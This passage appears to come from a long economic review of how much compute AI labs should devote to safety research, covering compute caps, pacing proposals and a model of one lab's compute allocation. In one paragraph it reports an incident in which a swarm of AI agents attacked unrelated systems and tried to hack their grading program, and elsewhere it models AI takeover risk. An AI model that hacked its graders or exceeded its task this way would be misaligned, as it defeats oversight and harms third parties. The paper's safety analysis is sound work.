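Under a risk limit, companies could choose whatever reduced the danger most cheaply, such as a safer method that needs ten times as much compute. The share of compute devoted to safety would then depend on those choices. But the limit needs assessors who can estimate the monthly risk of an unprecedented disaster and resist pressure from the companies they assess. The AI Futures Project recognises both difficulties, which are the main reason to consider cruder rules about compute.

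By November two of its researchers, Larsen and Dean, had proposed a ceiling on the share of compute that improves capabilities, instead of a minimum share for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent ceiling from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress once AI does the research. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up a more durable system.

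A ceiling on compute for capabilities can raise safety's share even if it sets no requirement for safety. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, compute for improving capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of the total. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. If all that other research is safety work, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 37 percent. The company would then pass Bengio's one-third mark, mainly because its capabilities research had shrunk.

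### Pacing without a compute share

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing down but doesn't say how much compute safety should get (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

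Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. Current models do show it, so researchers can learn from them.

The waiting formula shows roughly how strong that belief has to be. At a risk of 5 percent, the cautious planner with γ = 2 should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points, while Bostrom's planner would need a reduction of about 2.3 points, nearly half the risk. Both should wait if "greatly" means halving the risk in a year, but only the cautious planner should if it means cutting the risk by a tenth. The delay has to apply to the whole industry, which is why Amodei wants coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian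 ones.

His first step, which Anthropic has taken alone, is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for legislation, including risk assessments and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. In economic terms, he believes the risk elasticity is well above zero, but he does not give the estimate of it that would be needed to calculate a compute share.

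Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down, setting aside time more than compute. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. The AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months for a similar rule, roughly twenty times as long. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks very substantial when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, so competition appears to limit how long one company will delay.

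Waiting periods still depend on knowing where the chips are. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs audited accounts of compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei and his industry design the rules. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. This conflict of interest doesn't make the argument for pacing wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the numbers, since a leading company gains from rules that preserve the current ranking.

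So far the American government hasn't set a fixed share for safety compute, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 doesn't contain one. Amodei says the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which would help outsiders learn what share of compute laboratories devote to safety.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research organisation in Washington, proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Only companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff away from that work. Those resources could instead go to serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand the effects, for example through better biosecurity.

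The case for this approach is that slowing AI delays benefits such as cures for disease, and a fixed share would do this even if the danger never appears. IFP wants policies that do little harm if the risks prove small, and expects that even paced research could advance much faster than research does today. The proposal relies on someone noticing the threshold in time. If capabilities grow exponentially, a government might have very little time between the warning and the danger. IFP leaves open how long policymakers would have and how best to divide the resources that pacing would free, so the proposal doesn't set a safety share either.

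OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Under his proposal, none would cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A laboratory that wanted to advance would therefore have its own reason to fund safety research, and would choose the share of compute that got it to the milestone soonest. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could make its models more capable at that stage without approaching the limit.

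### The figures on a common total

The comparison assumes that a laboratory uses 60 percent of its compute for research, as Anthropic did in 2025, unless a proposal specifies the split. The last column applies each share to the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute that year.

| Figure | Share of research compute | Share of all compute | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, as a share of its compute at the end of 2025 | 2 percent | 1.2 percent | $80 million |
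| Anthropic's estimate for a week of July 2026 | 6 percent | 3.6 percent | $250 million |
| Safety minimum at its starting level, with 70 percent for customers | 17 percent | 5 percent | $340 million |
| Hypothetical company after the cut to capability research | 37 percent | 11 percent | $750 million |
| One third of research budgets, applied to compute | 33 percent | 20 percent | $1.4 billion |
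| OpenAI's pledge as Altman described it in 2024 | 33 percent | 20 percent | $1.4 billion |
| Safety minimum at its later level, with 70 percent for customers | 83 percent | 25 percent | $1.7 billion |

The first row assumes OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100 equivalents by the time of the pledge, and the fourth counts all research outside capabilities as safety. OpenAI's pledge ranges from 1.2 to 20 percent of all compute, depending on the version. Altman's version would have given safety about as much compute as Bengio's proposal, because Altman's 20 percent applies to all compute and Bengio's third applies only to research compute. The hypothetical company gives safety a larger share of its research compute than Bengio asks for, but only about half as many chips as his proposal would, because it does much less research.

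Even the largest of these shares is small compared with a national economy. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If all five devoted a quarter of their compute to safety, safety would get at most an eighth of the world's total. An eighth of a year's investment is at most about $125 billion, or 0.4 percent of American GDP. If all five instead matched Anthropic's 3.6 percent, the amount would be at most $18 billion.

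These are rough upper limits, because a year's investment exceeds the cost of using the installed chips for a year. At these limits, the most ambitious compute proposal would be close to the $100 billion that Jones considers straightforward to justify, and well below the $310 billion or more that he favours. The proposals for fixed shares include no estimate of how much that safety compute would reduce the risk.

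## A model of one laboratory's compute: customers, capability research and safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Gan, estimates how much risk a single laboratory would remove by devoting a given share of its compute to safety research, and examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, a regulator divides the laboratory's compute among these three uses during a takeoff period, which begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The laboratory's total compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does.

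### The equations

At full speed, before the regulator changes anything, capability research gets 50 percent of all compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Safety research therefore gets 9 percent of research compute, somewhat more than the 6 percent Anthropic reported for a week in July.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε.

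Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is the laboratory's total compute, and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is at research. Gan lets φ rise tenfold over the period because better models speed up the work on their successors. With ε at 1/2, halving the research share slows progress by 29 percent at any moment. The total delay is proportionally smaller because a slowed laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The laboratory takes 18 months at full speed and 22 with half the research share. With half the share and no growth in compute, it would take more than 25.

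Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by

dS/dt = σ · [½ + ½ · √(s/0.05)],

where s is safety's share of all compute and σ is safety productivity. Half the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share raises total learning by only a fifth. Gan's value for σ is 0.086 a month, which means that a month of learning at the 5 percent share lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent. In the baseline this knowledge never goes out of date.

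The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The h term is state risk and the k term is transition risk. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. At full speed, each accounts for half of the total hazard, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of capability development, which takes only the last three of the 18 months because progress accelerates. Over the whole period, the hazard adds up to a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI that people still control could help align its successors.

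### Where the risk figures come from

The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan also uses the group's figure of 40 percent risk under a risk limit, but attributes the whole reduction to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. The laboratory keeps learning about safety during the pause, and Gan sets σ so that the pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

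Gan therefore credits safety research with some of what the group attributed to safer methods and stricter controls, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. The choice affects the results quite a lot. In Gan's baseline, the best schedule of safety spending leaves a 51 percent risk. That remaining risk is 58 percent if the pause would have lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause would have lowered it to 30 percent.

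### The regulator's two limits

The regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe under a cap on lost customer services and a limit on delay. Gan measures services by the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality. Doubling customers' compute therefore raises the value of their services by 41 percent, and the last chip they receive is worth half as much as the average one. This index has no prices, so it cannot show who would bear the cost in money.

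In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate, and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay represents the risk that a rival might overtake the laboratory. It matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The best rules Gan finds in the main cases delay capabilities by at most 5.5 months, so the cap on lost services is the limit that restricts safety compute.

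That cap almost entirely determines the constant safety share. If capability research keeps its 50 percent and customers get a constant share i of all compute, their services are √(i/0.45) of the full-speed level. Setting this equal to 1 − 0.115 gives i = 35.2 percent, which leaves 14.8 percent for safety. This is the largest constant share the regulator can set within the cap without slowing capabilities. Gan chose the 11.5 percent cap, and a looser one would allow a larger share.

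### What the extra safety compute achieves

A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. This is about three times the share at full speed, but safety knowledge grows only 36 percent faster. The hazard at the end of the period, when the danger is greatest, is still 43 percent lower than it would have been. Cumulative hazard falls by 38 percent, which corresponds to an average risk elasticity of about 0.44 over this range. This elasticity is close to the higher of the two values in the earlier worked examples and depends on the same judgement about the pause.

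Customers would notice the change mainly at the start. Their share of compute would fall immediately from 45 to 35 percent, but total compute grows so fast that they would be back to their original number of chips in about two months.

The regulator can lower the risk further at the same cost by varying the safety share over time. The best rule with a single change gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, which lowers the risk to 52 percent. A rule with twelve steps instead of two lowers it to 51 percent. Under that rule, the share starts above a third, falls at every step and is back at 5 percent by about month 15.

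The next table gives the same rules for different levels of risk at full speed. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range. The main alternative is 25 percent, a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| Safety's share of all compute | Risk, if 75 percent at full speed | Risk, if 25 percent | Risk, if 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent | 16.3 percent | 3.1 percent |
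| 25.8 percent for 12 months, then 5 percent | 52 percent | 14.2 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Above a third at first, falling to 5 percent by month 15 | 51 percent | 13.8 percent | 2.6 percent |

Each rule reduces the cumulative hazard by the same fraction in every column, because changing the full-speed risk multiplies all the hazard by a constant. So people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on the best schedule for a given sacrifice by customers, if they agreed about safety productivity.

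Early safety research is better because the knowledge gained in the first year is available in the last three months, when most of the hazard arrives. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes chips from them early, because there are fewer chips and the models are worse. The first 12 months are two-thirds of the takeoff period but provide only about 43 percent of its services. The two-stage rule uses about 5 percent less safety compute in total than the constant rule, yet it lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points more.

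During those 12 months, safety gets 25.8 percent of all compute, which is 34 percent of research compute. That is almost exactly the third that Bengio and his co-authors asked for, but the match is a coincidence, because Gan's figure depends on the 11.5 percent cap.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

So far all the extra safety compute has come from customers, which leaves every capability on schedule. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but better models arrive later. The takeoff period also ends later. In Gan's model, the laboratory no longer needs capability research after that and can give customers the chips it used for that research, so the delay makes customers wait longer for them.

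We can compare the two sources by moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the 14.8 percent rule. Under that rule, customers have 35.2 percent of compute and receive 88.5 percent of their full-speed services, an average of about 2.5 percent per point. Because value to customers grows with the square root of their compute, the next point they give up is worth half that average, so they lose 1.26 percent of takeoff-period services.

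A point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. If i_c is the customers' share after development ends, the cost to them, again as a percentage of takeoff-period services, is

0.95 + 1.81 · (√(i_c/i) − 1).

The 0.95 is the loss from getting better models later, and the other term is the loss from getting the freed chips later. At the end of the takeoff period, model quality stays the same but the customers' share jumps from i to i_c, so the expression in brackets is the proportional rise in the services they receive. The 1.81 is what three days of services are worth just before the end of the period, when they are most valuable.

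Slowing research also does something for safety that taking chips from customers does not. It gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives. Against this, the laboratory spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. In the baseline the extra learning matters much more, and a point taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. Capability research is therefore the cheaper source if it costs less than 1.25 × 1.26 = 1.57 percent of services. Setting the formula equal to 1.57 gives a rise in services of 34 percent at the end of development, and so

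i_c = 0.352 × 1.34² = 63.5 percent.

The extra safety compute should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5 percent of compute after development ends, but some should come from capability research if they would get less. Gan considers one case in which customers can use all the freed chips, which raises their share to 95 percent, and another in which they can use none, which leaves it at 45 percent.

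| Source of one more point for safety | Cost, as a share of takeoff-period services | Cumulative hazard removed | Hazard removed per 1 percent of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26 percent | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Research, if customers can use all freed chips | 2.11 percent | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 1.18 percent | 0.041 | 0.035 |

If customers can use none of the freed chips, the best constant rule leaves them their full 45 percent of the compute, cuts capability research to 40.7 percent and gives safety 14.3 percent. The risk is 55 percent instead of 58, and development ends about five weeks late. But if the regulator can also vary the shares over time, allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. At this level of sacrifice, doing the safety research early matters more than whether its compute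 comes from customers or capability research.

Evidence on which case is more realistic is mixed. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has exceeded capacity. Anthropic also warns there that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to its needs if those changed. Delay would still sacrifice a lot if chips moved to customers gradually. If the shift took 6 to 24 months after development ended, finishing late would postpone all of it, and customers would be an even better source of compute. Delay would sacrifice little if customers' ability to use chips grew slowly on a fixed schedule, regardless of how early development ended. In that case, research would become the better source if customers needed more than about four and a half years from the start of the takeoff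 period before they could use every chip.

Gan also shows how an unnoticed assumption about the end of development can make a long slowdown look better than it is. Suppose customers can use all the compute, but their share returns to 45 percent when development ends. A regulator can then put 34 percent into safety at first, cut capability research to 2 percent halfway through, and give customers 93 percent until development ends in month 28. The risk falls to 39 percent at the same official cost, because customers are better off with the slowed laboratory than with the finished one, and their gains appear to offset the cost of delay. Gan rejects this result, since nobody would have a reason to take the chips away from customers at the end. Any claim that a long slowdown does customers little harm should be checked for the same assumption.

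### Larger sacrifices by customers

Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, while cuts to capability research don't become more harmful in the same way. The threshold therefore rises with the size of the sacrifice. If the cap on lost services is above 30 percent, some of the compute should come from research even if customers could use every freed chip.

| Cap on lost services | Equivalent in average months of service | Risk if all compute comes from customers | Risk if research can be cut and customers can use freed chips | Risk if research can be cut and they can't |
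|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 2.1 | 51 percent | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| 34.5 percent | 6.2 | 36 percent | 34 percent | 28 percent |
| 69.1 percent | 12.4 | 30 percent | 21 percent | 14.5 percent |

All of these use twelve steps and start from the 75 percent risk. The delays are modest, at most 2.8 months with the largest sacrifice if customers can use the freed chips and 5.1 months if they can't. Gan searched only stepped rules of this kind and cannot guarantee that the results are the best possible, though repeated searches from different starting points mostly ended at the same rules.

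Measured over five years, even the largest sacrifice shrinks to 2.2 percent of services, because compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in that time. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but Gan regards that as a fast case and doesn't forecast that it will continue. The figures for the takeoff period are a safer guide to the effect on customers.

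Under these larger caps, the regulator makes any cuts to research mostly at the start. In the 34.5 percent case where customers can use the freed chips, research is back at 50 percent by the time capability has covered about 15 percent of the distance. An early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before every later capability arrives, and the laboratory spends that time with models that are not yet very dangerous.

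The AI Futures Project and Bostrom would instead put most of the delay at the end, when they expect safety research to be most productive. Gan's baseline holds safety productivity constant as models improve, so evidence about how that productivity changes would greatly help settle the disagreement.

Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of the effects of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety. If those shares hold throughout the takeoff period, with the capability spillover that the group assumes, the risk is about 19 percent and development ends about ten months late. Without the spillover, development would end about 15 months late, past the 12-month limit. If customers could use all the freed chips, the ten-month delay would make them lose nearly twice the services of the whole takeoff period, because they would wait that long for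 the finished model and the larger share of compute that comes with it. Gan's largest sacrifice, which varies the shares over time, lowers the risk to 21 percent with about a third of that loss.

The model does not determine how much customers should give up, but Jones's dollar values for a life provide a way to estimate it. Suppose the risk at full speed is only 5 percent, and treat loss of control as equivalent to everyone's death. The best schedule under the 11.5 percent cap removes 2.4 percentage points of risk, which at $10 million a life is worth about $81 trillion to Americans alone. Customers would lose 2.1 months of the laboratory's services, worth $175 billion if the services are worth $1 trillion a year to them. Even if the full-speed risk were 0.1 percent, the benefit would be about $1.6 trillion. A planner who accepted Gan's value for safety productivity would therefore want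 a far larger safety budget. Concern about rivals would be a better reason than lost services to choose a smaller one.

### Why safety comes early here and late in the growth models

In the growth models, safety's share rises as society gets richer because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, "Safety is a luxury". In Gan's model, compute for safety falls relative to compute for customers over the takeoff period.

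The result follows from comparing the last chip in each use. A chip in safety research is worth more when there is more hazard still ahead, because it reduces all of it. A chip that serves customers is worth more as models improve. At the best allocation the two values are equal, and for the square-root forms Gan uses, the ratio of safety's share to customers' share then changes at the rate

2 · (growth of σ) − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ · dF/dt.

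Here A is the hazard still ahead, G is the growth rate of total compute, r is the discount rate, and μ·dF/dt is the rate at which model quality for customers improves. Only discounting and the rising productivity of safety research favour doing that research later. If its productivity stays constant, compute growth alone, after discounting, makes the ratio fall by at least 10 percent a month.

Gan traces the difference from the growth models to three assumptions:

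- **Services keep their weight as they grow.** The cap treats a unit of lost services as equally costly at every date. In the growth models, extra consumption counts for less as people get richer.
- **The danger ends with the takeoff period.** The hazard still ahead shrinks to nothing, so safety knowledge gained near the end has little left to protect. In the growth models, dangerous technology remains a problem for centuries.
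- **Safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount.** Five percent of a large stock of chips teaches the laboratory no more than five percent of a small one, while customers benefit from every added chip. In Aschenbrenner's original model, by contrast, a growing population produces more safety ideas and more safety goods.

The assumption about shares is the hardest to defend for a field that runs experiments on chips. If the part of safety learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the total, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to do safety research early, though the other two reasons would remain. If some danger continued after the takeoff period, the ratio would still fall, but more slowly.

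Rising safety productivity could reverse the order. If productivity rose steadily with capability, it would have to grow more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff period for the ratio to rise at any point, and even that might not be enough. Bostrom's scenarios imply a larger jump, but it comes after development is complete, when the danger in Gan's baseline is already over. Bostrom and Gan therefore also disagree about when the dangerous period ends, and better measurements of safety research wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

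### What reverses the choice between customers and research

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to several inputs that nobody knows well. In the next table, "depends" means the answer still depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 percent | Depends |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97 percent | Research |
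| Capability research starts with 35 percent of compute | 47 percent | Customers |
| Progress responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98 percent | Research |
| Progress is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41 percent | Customers |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116 percent | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38 percent | Customers |
| Value of services rises with the fourth root of their quantity | 240 percent | Research |
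| Value of services rises with the three-quarters power | 43 percent | Customers |

A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research is a better source of chips for safety than customers are, however many chips customers can use. Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research causes less delay when its share is large or when progress responds little to compute. When most safety learning happens without dedicated compute, moving chips to safety achieves little, but slowing capability research still gives all the learning more time. If the productivity of safety research falls below about a sixth of its baseline value, the extra time mostly adds exposure to state risk, and slowing capability research loses its advantage.

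Other changes affect the threshold less. Takeoff periods between 9 and 36 months give thresholds between 61 and 63.5 percent. With a longer period, each cut to research adds more months, but customers also go without their chips for longer. Danger that continues after development ends raises the threshold to at most 66 percent.

Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers who already can't buy as much as they want. On Gan's reading of the company's registration statement, paying customers received at most 38 percent of its spending on compute in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 73 percent for everything else in the 2026 period, and the model favours cutting research once research's share passes 64 percent.

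The 73 percent figure overstates capability research because it includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work. Epoch AI, which Gan also cites, estimates that research made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. So the answer could differ between laboratories, or from year to year at the same one.

Evidence on prices also favours taking compute from research rather than from customers. Gan cites estimates that, in the short run, a 1 percent rise in the price of using language models reduces purchases by only slightly more than 1 percent. Under ordinary pricing, this implies that the value of extra services falls off much faster than a square root, so customers lose a lot when chips are taken from them. Customers may adjust more over several years, so this evidence is weaker for a lasting change than for a short one.

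All these comparisons count only the services lost to a delay. They leave out the deaths of people waiting for better medicine, which were Bostrom's main reason for hurrying. Someone who shares that concern would want to take more compute from customers than Gan's threshold suggests.

The model also has only one laboratory, which follows the regulator's allocation and has no goals of its own. It represents the laboratory's rival as a fixed 12-month limit, so the rival never reacts to what the laboratory does. Gan lists both as limitations, along with the assumption that regulation doesn't affect how many chips companies buy. A company that expected to lose a third of its capability compute might build fewer data centres, or build them where the rule didn't apply.

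The regulator must also be able to tell the three uses of compute apart. Anthropic plans its compute as a single total instead of tracking each workload, and its 6 percent figure relied on rough labels. Gan doesn't compare compute shares with a direct limit on risk. Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings examines such limits. Gan separately considers which fixed share a regulator should choose before knowing how well safety research works.

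## How strongly risk responds to safety spending

The models differ most in how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. In Gan's baseline, roughly tripling a laboratory's safety compute cuts the cumulative hazard by more than a third. In Jones's baseline, tripling a country's safety spending from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of GDP cuts the risk by 0.7 percent. Nobody has measured either response. Each comes from the model's risk function, an equation that gives the risk at every level of spending.

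### The risk functions side by side

Let s be the share of GDP that a society spends on safety each year for a decade, and δ(s) the chance of catastrophe in that decade. Jones divides the risk into a part that spending can remove, φ, and a part that it can't:

δ(s) = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−as)].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending. In the baseline, φ is one half and a is 6.9, so each extra percent of GDP spent on safety removes about 7 percent of the remaining removable risk. The risk elasticity is then as/(e^(as) + 1). It is close to zero when spending is small, because a 1 percent increase in a tiny budget barely reduces risk. It peaks at 0.28 when spending reaches 18 percent of GDP, then falls as the removable risk runs out.

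In Aschenbrenner's original growth model, the elasticity has the same value, β, at every level of spending. If we leave out the danger that consumption adds, and treat safety output as proportional to spending, the risk is

δ(s) = δ₁ · (s/s₁)^(−β),

where δ₁ is the risk at today's spending, s₁. With his illustrative β of 0.3, every doubling of the budget removes 19 percent of the remaining risk, however large the budget already is. The risk has no floor. It also has no ceiling, since the formula gives an infinite hazard to a society that spends nothing.

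In the later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is instead proportional to (1 − s)^b, where 1 − s is the share of potential output that people consume. With b at 2, as in their simulation, spending the first percent of GDP on safety removes 2 percent of the risk. The elasticity is then 2s/(1 − s), which starts at zero and rises without limit as s approaches 1.

For Gan's laboratory, with its growing stock of safety knowledge, the formula

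δ(s) = δ₁ · exp[−0.67 · (√(s/s₁) − 1)]

matches the model's cumulative hazard to within about 2 percent for safety shares between 5 and 30 percent of compute, where s₁ is the usual 5 percent. The elasticity is about 0.34 at the usual share and doubles each time the share quadruples. It may seem odd that the elasticity rises when the returns to compute diminish. But a 1 percent increase in a large budget is more compute than a 1 percent increase in a small one, and under the square root the larger increase still buys more knowledge.

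The simplest function is a threshold, where the risk stays at δ₀ below some level of spending, s*, and is zero at or above it. The elasticity is zero on either side of s* and has no finite value at s*.

To compare the functions, suppose a society already spends 0.1 percent of GDP on safety, or about $29 billion a year in the United States. The next table applies Gan's formula to multiples of that amount. The formula's results stop at 2 percent of GDP because a laboratory that starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety can increase that share at most twentyfold.

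| Share of GDP | Jones | Aschenbrenner | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Gan | Threshold at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.22 | out of range | risk drops to zero |
| 30 percent | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.86 | out of range | 0 |

The three economy-wide models give nearly the same elasticity when safety spending is 10 percent of GDP, but their elasticities differ by a factor of more than 100 when it is 0.1 percent, which is much closer to what any society might spend soon.

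### The same risk with different functions

To see how much the choice of function changes the optimal share, we can find that share under each function for the same planner. As in the earlier worked example, the planner has logarithmic utility and values survival at 15 decades of consumption. Every function gives the same risk at today's spending of 0.1 percent of GDP.

| Risk function | Best share if the risk is 1 percent | Risk left | Best share if the risk is 10 percent | Risk left |
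|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, half the risk removable | 0 | 1 percent | 20 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Aschenbrenner, elasticity 0.3 | 1.8 percent | 0.4 percent | 10 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, b = 2 | 0 | 1 percent | 42 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Gan, square-root learning | 2 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 0.15 percent |
| Threshold at 10 percent of GDP | 10 percent | 0 | 10 percent | 0 |
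| Threshold at 20 percent of GDP | 0 | 1 percent | 20 percent | 0 |

The 5 percent for Gan's function stretches the formula past the twentyfold limit, so it is only a rough guide.

The six planners agree about the danger, the value of survival and the curvature of utility, yet for a 1 percent risk their spending ranges from nothing to a tenth of GDP. Their ranking by spending also changes with the size of the risk. Gan's function justifies more spending than Jones's when the risk is 1 percent, but only a quarter as much when it is 10 percent. If research works as well as Gan assumes, a modest budget removes nearly all of the danger, and the planner has little reason to spend more. Under Jones's function, only half of the danger can be removed, and removing it takes heavy spending.

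A higher elasticity doesn't always justify a larger budget. The share formula multiplies the elasticity by the risk that remains at the chosen level of spending, and effective research makes that risk small. The earlier comparisons leave out this effect because they held the risk fixed while the elasticity changed.

### When too little achieves nothing

If the parts of safety work are useful only together, spending might reduce risk very little until it passes a threshold. An alignment method that a very capable model can get around may protect people little better than no method.

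The planner in the example would pay at most 1 − e^(−15δ) of GDP to remove the whole risk, which is 14 percent for a 1 percent risk and 78 percent for a 10 percent risk. The planner should spend exactly the threshold amount if it is below this maximum, and nothing if it is above. With a 10 percent risk, the planner should therefore spend 75 percent of GDP if that is the threshold, but nothing if the threshold is 80 percent. Spending only part of the threshold amount is worse than spending nothing, because society bears the cost and keeps all of the risk.

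If a planner doesn't know where the threshold lies, the expected risk falls gradually as spending rises. Suppose the planner thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 percent of GDP. Each extra percent of GDP then removes, on average, a twentieth of the original risk. If that risk is 1 percent, the reduction isn't worth the money and the best share is zero, but if it is 10 percent, the best share is 20 percent. A smooth risk function can therefore describe a planner's beliefs reasonably well even if the real response is a sudden drop. But it doesn't predict the results of the first projects. A trial programme that spent less than the threshold would find no effect, and a society that judged the field by that trial would give up too early.

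Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, define the threshold by capability instead of spending. Safety research and institutions can cope with AI up to a capability level that rises at a fixed speed g. The hazard is zero while the most capable model is at or below that level. Above it, the hazard may jump at once to λ₀, and it can rise further as the gap D between the model and that level widens.

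The two firms in the model can't change g, but suppose a society could pay to raise it. Suppose also that the frontier has already passed the safe level, and that the hazard is λ₀ at any distance above that level. If developers keep advancing at full speed (1 unit a year), raising g from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the hazard at λ₀, because the gap still widens. But if they pause until safety catches up, the wait lasts D/g years, where D is the gap, and the cumulative hazard is λ₀·D/g. With a gap of half a unit, a g of 0.25 and a hazard of 5 percent a year, the pause takes two years and adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. Doubling g to 0.5 would cut the pause to one year and the added hazard to 0.05.

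So the same research can have an elasticity of zero or one, depending on whether developers are willing to wait for it. This is a reason to doubt that the elasticity depends on safety research alone.

### Where the parameters come from

Jones chose his parameters by judgement, and he has no data on what share of the risk spending can remove. At the spending levels he calculates as optimal, the elasticity is 0.058 if that share is a fifth and 0.70 if it is four-fifths, a twelvefold difference.

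Aschenbrenner looked for evidence in how output and danger grew over the past century. His evidence on danger comes partly from the Doomsday Clock, which reflects the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' own judgement of how close the world is to disaster. But even perfect data on the hazard would have left the elasticity unknown, because when consumption and safety output grow at the same rate, the hazard depends only on ε − β, the difference between the two exponents. An ε of 0.4 with a β of 0.3 predicts the same history as an ε of 1.4 with a β of 1.3, yet safety spending would be more than four times as effective in the second case. Researchers would have to observe safety spending change while consumption stayed constant to tell the two cases apart.

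Modellers have varied their assumptions about what creates risk more than about how safety spending reduces it. Besides the logarithmic hazard function described earlier, *The Economics of p(doom)* uses one that levels off at a maximum as consumption grows, but neither function includes safety spending.

Gan's figure for safety productivity depends on a single judgement, that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. At the usual safety share, this gives an elasticity of 0.34. The elasticity would be 0.23 if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 0.46 if it lowered the risk to 30 percent.

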